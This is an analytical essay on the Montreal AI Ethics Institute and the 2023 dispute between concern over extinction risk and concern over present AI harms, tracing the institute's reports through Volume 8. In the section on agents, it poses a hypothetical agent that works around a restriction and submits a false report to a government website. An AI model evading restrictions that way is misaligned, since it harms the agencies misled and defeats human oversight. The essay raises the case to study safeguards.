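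Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the history of technology suggested a different danger, the people who control it. Their argument is a reason not to leave safety to the executives who signed, but a weaker reason to doubt the risk itself, since a company can be both greedy and careless with a dangerous machine.

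Critics can make their best argument without ruling out extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argued that any path to catastrophe passes through several points where people could stop it, and that work on known problems strengthens those points. Better control of surveillance and fake images would then reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. The other side replies that some dangers have no small, present-day version to practise on. For example, a rule against biased hiring software doesn't show an engineer how to control a system that can deceive its testers.

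Supporters of the letter could also answer that it did mention present problems, since it asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over all jobs. The critics' claim that the warnings drew attention away from such problems is partly a factual one, and one large case counts against it. European lawmakers reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, after both statements, and it still covered policing, recruitment and education. The law might have been stricter without the concern about long-term risk, but legislators had clearly not abandoned present harms.

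### What the institute wrote about the two statements

None of the 23 issue titles from 2023 mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement. Timing may explain the absence of the pause letter. The year's first issue, #116, featured *Democratising AI* (2023), a research summary that the institute had posted on 9 May, so the Brief was probably not appearing in March, when the letter came out. The Brief was appearing by the time of the extinction statement. The institute's *Blog* shows new posts on 1 and 2 June about privacy, misinformation, machine morality, European regulation and putting AI ethics into practice.

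The titles are an imperfect test because each lists only a few of an issue's contents. The title of issue #128, for example, gives no sign of the warning, but the issue's news digest on access to AI reports it. According to the digest, the heads of the laboratories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war and wanted to restrict access to powerful models, while Meta released its own freely. The extinction statement itself contains no proposal about access. The digest ends with the question of whether people should trust companies or democratic processes to shape the technology, and it contains no judgment on whether the warning was right.

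The institute lists two articles that Gupta wrote for Tech Policy Press in 2023, one on governance as a business opportunity and one on "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval. In June, three weeks after the extinction statement, he told Tech Brew's *Coworking* (2023) that his job was "taming machines and the humans building those machines" so that people would not end up serving the machines. He then said "More seriously" and described his practical work. The joke borrows an image from the debate about long-term risk, but it is weak evidence of his position in that debate.

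The nearest thing to an official view is an earlier passage on superintelligence in the institute's January 2021 advice to the US commission. The institute was sceptical about the timing and likelihood of such systems, but it did not accuse the people who studied them of causing a distraction. It wrote this nearly two years before ChatGPT, and Gupta may no longer have held the same view in 2023.

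### What its choice of subjects implies

The research summaries and essays focus mostly on present harms. The 2023 titles cover bias, carbon emissions, artists' livelihoods, credit reporting and military AI, and none mentions extinction or superintelligence. Regular readers would have learned much more about auditing hiring tools than about controlling AI systems more capable than their developers.

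The writers, however, came from both sides of the dispute. Issue #116 summarised *Democratising AI* (2023) by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, who worked at organisations including Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford group concerned with advanced AI. The paper distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, a fairer division of its profits and a public say in its governance, and warns that these aims can conflict. Publishing a model's code, for instance, lets more people build with it but takes away the public's chance to decide whether it should be released. One of the June posts, on how European rules might spread to other countries, had a co-author from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of academic work on the far future.

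The institute also published writers who wanted to calm the dispute. A research summary in *AI Ethics Brief #125* traces the name-calling among AI researchers to a philosophical difference. "Atomists" think that facts can and should be kept separate from values, while "holists" think they cannot. The summary suggests four ways for the two groups to talk to each other.

*Oppenheimer As A Timely Warning to the AI Community* (Rigley, 2023) went further and joined the two concerns. Rigley, a doctoral student at Southampton, wrote that AI already takes people's jobs and misinforms them every day, and that although nobody had yet built its equivalent of the nuclear bomb, "we will". She rejected the defence that technology is neutral and only its users do wrong. Her argument depends on using "destroy the world" in two senses, literal destruction and an arms race that permanently changed the world.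 Those dangers may need different remedies. The institute's *Spotlight* page lists no other featured article since the previous November, so the editors evidently thought the piece deserved attention.

Schneier on Security (2023) proposed recognising the camps by their vocabulary, since some people describe AI's dangers in terms of safety and others in terms of ethics, security or economics. The institute does not fit this division, because it has "ethics" in its name but also lists "Safety and Security" among its six core principles and names the US AI Safety Institute Consortium as a partner. Safety can mean ordinary reliability, so neither the principle nor the partnership proves that the institute is concerned with extinction.

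### Earlier signs in Volume 4

This mixture predates the dispute. Volume 4 included "The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values", by Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman. Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, is a central subject of research on long-term risk. Leahy, one of the volume's panellists, later campaigned against the race to build superintelligence.

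A researcher's employer does not always indicate which dangers the researcher works on. Alexa Hagerty, on the same panel, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but her essay was about giving affected communities a role in research.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas addressed the division in the work they summarised for the volume. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Judges, for example, can agree on a verdict without sharing a theory of justice. Similarly, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control might both want independent experts to inspect a powerful model before its release. Stix and Maas thought such agreements would give both groups more influence on policy than a public feud.

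### "Risks vs. Harms"

The institute published its most direct article on the subject in March 2025, after Gupta's death, and labels it an opinion piece. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) criticizes researchers for confusing damage that has happened with damage that has not. Pownall and Kanayama are from AIAAIC, an outside project that records incidents involving AI. A Microsoft classification, for example, lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing safeguard injures nobody until something goes wrong. The International AI Safety Report, written for a summit in Paris, described AIAAIC's own list of harms as a list of hazards.

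They blame the lack of standard definitions, and also people's motives. They say companies prefer to discuss future dangers because these carry no liability, the press prefers stories about superintelligence to stories about biased software, and some researchers enjoy the mathematics. They offer no evidence about what any particular company intended. They recommend that governments put existing harms first and still support research on existential risk, an approach they call a "dual focus".

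The distinction between risk and harm is useful for anyone compiling statistics, but it does not support everything the paper uses it to argue. The paper defines risks as negative impacts that "will occur", when a risk is something that may occur. It also treats the difference between risk and harm as if it were the difference between distant and present dangers. A biased hiring program has harmed the applicants it rejected and is a risk to the next one, so a law that prevents the next rejection addresses a risk, even though the danger is present.

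### AlgorithmWatch's explicit position

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit that investigates automated decisions, published a position in its own name, which the institute had not done. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a focus on superintelligence. Readers therefore know AlgorithmWatch's priorities and can argue with them, but they have to infer the institute's from a list of articles. The institute's educational mission may explain some of its reticence, but not all of it, since in 2020 it had taken firm positions on facial recognition and Mila's app.

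Müller and Spielkamp spend much of the AlgorithmWatch paper attacking longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by its size, so a 1 per cent chance of saving a trillion future people counts as saving ten billion lives. That is more than everyone now alive, and it outweighs almost any present concern. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are personal guesses, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips, and that rights are not quantities that a large enough benefit can outweigh. They also suggest that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as the erosion of democracy until governments can no longer cooperate, but concede that this would need research.

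These are serious objections to the arithmetic, but the case for the pause letter does not depend on it. Someone who expects dangerous systems within decades can worry about people already alive. Müller and Spielkamp also argue that long-term risk is a convenient subject for companies because it threatens no profits. Their argument fits a company that funds safety research while it keeps building, but not a demand that the company stop training its best models.

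Müller and Spielkamp make a stronger case about money. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had directed to safety research focused on alignment. They also cite a fellow it placed in the office of a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. The placement shows that Open Philanthropy had access to the Senate, but not that it changed any law. They conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible while one side's method always overrides the other's concerns. Stix and Maas had offered a way around this, because two groups can back the same inspection without agreeing on why it matters. Their approach works less well for a funder with a fixed budget, which still has to decide how much to spend on each danger.

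## New leadership and the reports of 2025 and 2026

Abhishek Gupta died on 30 September 2024, aged 31. Renjie Butalid, who had been building a startup in digital assets and risk management, returned to lead the institute. In an open letter that December, Butalid wrote that closing the institute had at times felt like the most straightforward option. He decided against it after talking to friends, advisers and the institute's small team.

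Butalid also promised to send out *The AI Ethics Brief* every two weeks and to turn the institute into an organisation with paid staff, researchers and funded projects. He planned a scholarship or seminar series at McGill in Gupta's memory. The Brief was still on schedule nearly two years later, and its page shows an issue every second Tuesday in September and October 2026. It gained about 5,000 subscribers in the eleven months to November 2025. At that rate, it would need almost 15 more years to reach Butalid's goal of 100,000.

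The institute's finances are harder to judge. In Volume 8 it lists a team of five, including an operations coordinator and a digital producer, but does not say which of them it pays. In the acknowledgements it thanks paying subscribers for sustaining the work and mentions no grant or corporate sponsor.

### Volume 7 and the change to essays

In November 2025 the institute published *The State of AI Ethics, Volume 7*, which Butalid edited with Connor Wright and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia. According to the institute's press release, 58 people contributed 48 essays in 17 chapters. The report's five parts cover governance, social justice, uses of AI in particular sectors, emerging technologies and collective action.

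The earlier volumes mostly summarised other people's papers and news stories. For Volume 7 the editors gathered original essays, many by people who deal with AI in their jobs. The record for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 7)* lists contributors from the Canadian actors' union ACTRA, a Singapore regulator, a London borough and the government of Nova Scotia. Using original essays removed the risk that a summariser would misread a paper, but some contributors were describing their own projects. Daniel Schiff, for example, wrote about a column that his research centre produces for the Brief, and in the same essay ranked the Brief and the State of AI Ethics reports among the most important contributions to AI ethics.

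### Butalid on power and literacy

In his foreword, Butalid argues that AI governance is fundamentally about power. He writes that the people who build AI systems and the people affected by them live in separate worlds, and that official consultations do little to bring them together. He gives the example of a 30-day consultation, which a large company can assign to its policy staff but a charity has to answer in unpaid time. Literacy matters because people can't use a consultation they have never heard of. Butalid therefore defines it as civic competence, which includes reading a governance framework, knowing when a policy process is under way and making oneself heard.

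His two themes are in some tension. If governments and companies exclude the public because it suits them, better-informed citizens will still be excluded. Butalid responds by pointing to arrangements that give people a formal say, such as data cooperatives, whose members decide together how others may use their data. He writes that these already work, but in the foreword he gives no example of one that changed a decision.

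He also cites a ranking by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that puts Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI literacy. The ranking comes from a survey in which people described their own training, knowledge and skill, so a modest population could score below an overconfident one. The scores also do not measure whether people could take part in a policy process.

### The claim that 95 per cent of AI pilots fail

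According to the foreword, 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected survey answers from 153 senior managers at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. This was not a random sample of companies, and the findings date from the first half of 2025.

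The figure is also not the failure rate of pilots. For AI tools built for a specific business task, the researchers reported that 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated one, 20 per cent had reached the pilot stage and 5 per cent had put one into successful use. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and the other 95 per cent of all organisations includes many that never ran one. Many more organisations, about 40 per cent, reported deploying general-purpose chatbots.

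Butalid blames the failures on "learning gaps" and poor integration, and compares them with the lack of literacy he sees in governance. In the MIT report, however, the learning gap is mainly a fault in the tools, which did not remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. The researchers denied that a shortage of talent was the main barrier. Their study supports Butalid's view that companies were buying AI faster than they could use it well, but not his suggestion that they needed better-educated users.

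### Ganapini's three loops

Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher who works with the institute, addresses companies that regard ethics as an obstacle. She argues that AI can destroy the human abilities that make it worth having, a process she calls a "capability-erosion feedback loop". She describes three versions:

- **Economic:** AI automates jobs without creating equivalent chances to develop new abilities, and workers lose both income and skills.
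- **Cognitive:** Students and employees hand over their thinking to AI, become worse at spotting its mistakes, and depend on it more.
- **Psychological:** AI systems choose what people watch, read and buy, and begin to do things such as writing and painting better than they can.

Only the cognitive version is clearly a loop as Ganapini describes it, because each round of dependence makes the next more likely. The economic version needs another step to close the loop, perhaps that poorer workers buy less of what AI helps to produce. In the psychological version, she doesn't specify which ability people lose or how losing it would make AI less useful.

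She recommends that organisations measure well-being when they evaluate AI, choose interfaces that exercise people's judgment, and buy systems that teach their users new skills. She expects companies that do so to earn higher returns. This may be true of firms whose staff have to check AI's work, but firms that replace their staff keep the savings while the rest of society bears most of the loss. Those firms would need a stronger reason to change, such as a law or a union contract.

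### Huang on regional blocs

In July 2025 the United States and China published rival AI plans within days of each other. The American plan favoured light regulation at home and the Chinese plan called for international cooperation. In Volume 7, Jimmy Huang, of the institute and McGill University, writes that groups of smaller countries responded by hedging, keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either.

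The evidence of hedging differs from bloc to bloc. Kenya joined an American-launched network of AI safety institutes, while Egypt hosted a conference held by the Chinese company Huawei. The two countries made different choices, and the African Union itself had not responded to either plan. Saudi Arabia is a better example of hedging, since it signalled support for the United States while a Saudi fund joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

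Most of Huang's examples also predate the two plans. The Saudi investment dates from May 2024, and a joint statement by South-East Asian countries, Gulf states and China dates from May 2025. These examples show that countries were already dividing their ties, but not how the plans affected those countries. Huang leaves open whether hedging brings real independence or only postpones a choice.

### Volume 8

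The institute published *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026), subtitled *Power, Fracture, Resistance*, on 10 November 2026. Butalid and Wright edited it. According to the institute's list of volumes, the report has 62 contributions by 91 people, at least 15 of whom also contributed to Volume 7. The contributors include Audrey Tang, who is Taiwan's cyber ambassador; two researchers from the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance; and two members of a Canadian film workers' union. More than 20 contributors work or study at Canadian universities and colleges. None lists an affiliation with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

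In May the institute had published a detailed outline in its *Call for Contributors* (2026) and invited people to change it. The chapter titles AIhub listed in *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026) show how much the final volume differs from that outline.

| Planned chapter, May 2026 | Closest published chapter, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The governance vacuum | None |
| Sovereignty, security and the new AI nationalism | AI sovereignty: compute, clouds and who gets a seat |
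| Democracy under algorithmic pressure | None |
| Oil, war and the AI economy | None |
| Labour justice in a contracting economy | AI at work and workers bargaining over it |
| Environmental costs in an age of scarcity | Data centres and communities |
| Healthcare AI: equity under pressure | Simulated care: triage, companions and robots |
| Agentic AI: accountability at speed | Same title |

Chapters on surveillance, military AI and the body also kept their planned titles. The planned chapter on disinformation is gone, but the volume still covers the subject, which AIhub lists among those that contributors examined. The first numbered part now opens with a chapter on participation, covering "clauses, assemblies, and assessments".

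The planned titles mostly named large forces such as war, scarcity and nationalism. Many of the published titles name a place or an activity where people might do something about AI, such as a workplace negotiation or a community near a data centre. The most likely reason is that the editors depended on what contributors could write from experience. A union member can describe bargaining over AI, but few people know first-hand how a war affects the price of computing power.

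### AI safety in the new reports

In a Volume 7 essay, Huang reads the Trump administration's renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a sign that AI governance had become a tool of competition between states. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and one of its new aims was "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Huang dates the renaming to July 2025, but the Commerce Department announced it on 3 June. Huang also describes a shift away from safety evaluation. The centre's remit did narrow towards national security, but the department kept it responsible for testing AI models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

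The outline for Volume 8 covered the subject in more depth. One proposed essay, "After the Pause That Never Came", would have discussed why promised international frameworks had not appeared. Its title evidently alludes to the 2023 pause letter. Another, "What Happened to AI Safety?", would have covered safety institutes, evaluation bodies and companies' responsible AI teams that had lost money or independence. This grouping is notable after the dispute of 2023 because it presents people who work on long-term risk and people who work on present harms as facing the same pressures.

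Both essays belonged to the abandoned chapter on the governance vacuum. Their subjects may be covered elsewhere, perhaps in the published chapter "Oversight built for another era", but AI safety has no chapter of its own.

The institute's Tech Futures column seems more suspicious of the large laboratories. Kherroubi Garcia's June 2026 piece, listed on the institute's *Insights & Perspectives* page, is titled "At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". "Frontier" is the industry's word for its most capable models, and "fear, uncertainty and doubt" is a common name for the tactic of frightening customers away from a rival. Another piece introduces a "Resist List".

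The outline's general introduction comes closer to the literature on long-term risk. In it, the institute warned of "a system of delegation so useful, ambient, and deeply integrated" that people stop noticing its terms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AI safety researchers, describes how a similar process could end in catastrophe. It argues that if AI replaces people as workers, advisers to voters and makers of culture, institutions will have less and less need to serve human interests, and people could lose control even if no machine rebels.

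### The chapter on agents

The two concerns overlap most directly in the chapter on agents. An AI agent carries out a task by itself, for instance by using websites and other software. In the May outline, the institute asked who is responsible when an agent causes harm and which decisions people should never delegate to one. It also listed possible safeguards, including limits on what an agent may do, human approval for important steps, records of its actions, and isolated test environments.

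Suppose a company tests an agent on the live internet, and the agent works around a restriction and submits a false report to a government website. Someone concerned with accountability would mainly ask what the company owes the government agency and how quickly it should admit what happened. A safety researcher would want to know why the agent evaded the restriction and whether a more capable one would do so in ways harder to detect. The safeguards on the institute's list would have to hold even when the agent does not cooperate, because a limit it can work around gives little protection. Reliable records would help both groups, since investigators need them to assign responsibility and researchers need them to study the behaviour. Stix and Maas had recommended this sort of agreement in Volume 4.

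### Partners

The institute lists four partners on its website: the Partnership on AI, the LF AI & Data Foundation, the AI Alliance and a consortium at the US standards agency NIST. It still calls the consortium the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, more than a year after the renaming that Huang described. Membership of the consortium doesn't imply much influence, since it had more than 200 members when it began in 2024. The institute has a closer link with the Partnership on AI, whose chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, contributed to Volume 8.

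Two organisations outside this list do more of the visible work. Kairoi, Kherroubi Garcia's company, helped to produce Volume 7. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University, which Schiff co-directs, has produced the column AI Policy Corner with the institute since March 2025. Students write most of the articles, drawing on AGORA, a database of AI laws, standards and other policy documents that GRAIL runs with Georgetown University. Students label each document using a fixed set of categories, and two researchers check each entry. This method is more systematic than the one Gupta used to choose material for the early reports, though the students still pick their own topics. In autumn 2026 these included Texas's AI training for public employees, military AI at the United Nations, and the role of private firms in AI security.

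### The comparison with AI Now

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, had also made power the theme of its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*. Amba Kak, one of its three authors, had contributed to the Montreal institute's Volume 2. Kak and her colleagues argue that a few companies hold power because they own chips, cloud computing, data and capital, which lets them shape the market whether or not their products serve the public. Butalid's foreword focuses more on who takes part in decisions. Better consultation would therefore address many of Butalid's complaints, but it would not change who owns the cloud.

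AI Now's report also describes talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, as a mythology that helps companies attract money and resist regulation. The Montreal institute publishes many writers, and Volume 8 includes a disclaimer that their views may not be the institute's own. This format makes room for people who would reject AI Now's position, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know what the institute recommends.

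### Evidence of influence

On 16 November 2026, six days after Volume 8 appeared, Butalid spoke to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee about surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal information to decide what to charge each customer. He called for a general ban and gave the example of a parent who urgently needs baby formula and has few alternatives, as Karadeglija reported in *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear* (2026). He distinguished surveillance pricing from pricing based on market conditions.

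This is good evidence that Parliament considers the institute worth hearing, but the connection with the reports is less direct. The institute's May outline included a proposed essay on surveillance pricing and grocery prices, and Sarah-Louise Ruder, who also testified that day, is among Volume 8's contributors. The committee could have found both witnesses without reading the volume. In 2023 Butalid was also one of at least 15 participants in a roundtable that informed *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), by The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University. The bill died when Parliament closed its session in January 2025.

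Press coverage of the reports is mixed evidence of outside interest. AIhub, a non-profit site supported by several AI research associations, covered Volume 8 independently, but its article describes the contents and quotes Butalid without assessing any essay. Innovating Canada's article on Volume 7 repeats the figures and much of the description from the institute's press release, so it is weak evidence.

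The institute's best-documented effect on teaching comes through AI Policy Corner. Schiff writes in Volume 7 that its student authors have gone on to graduate school, industry and internships with elected officials. However, they learned by writing for the institute rather than by reading its reports for a class, and ambitious students might have taken those paths anyway.

Citations would be a more direct test of whether researchers and officials use the reports. The institute has made citations easier to trace by giving Volumes 7 and 8 permanent digital identifiers and printing a suggested citation for individual essays in Volume 8. Volume 8 had been out for less than a month by early December 2026, so a low citation count at that point would be weak evidence of its eventual use.
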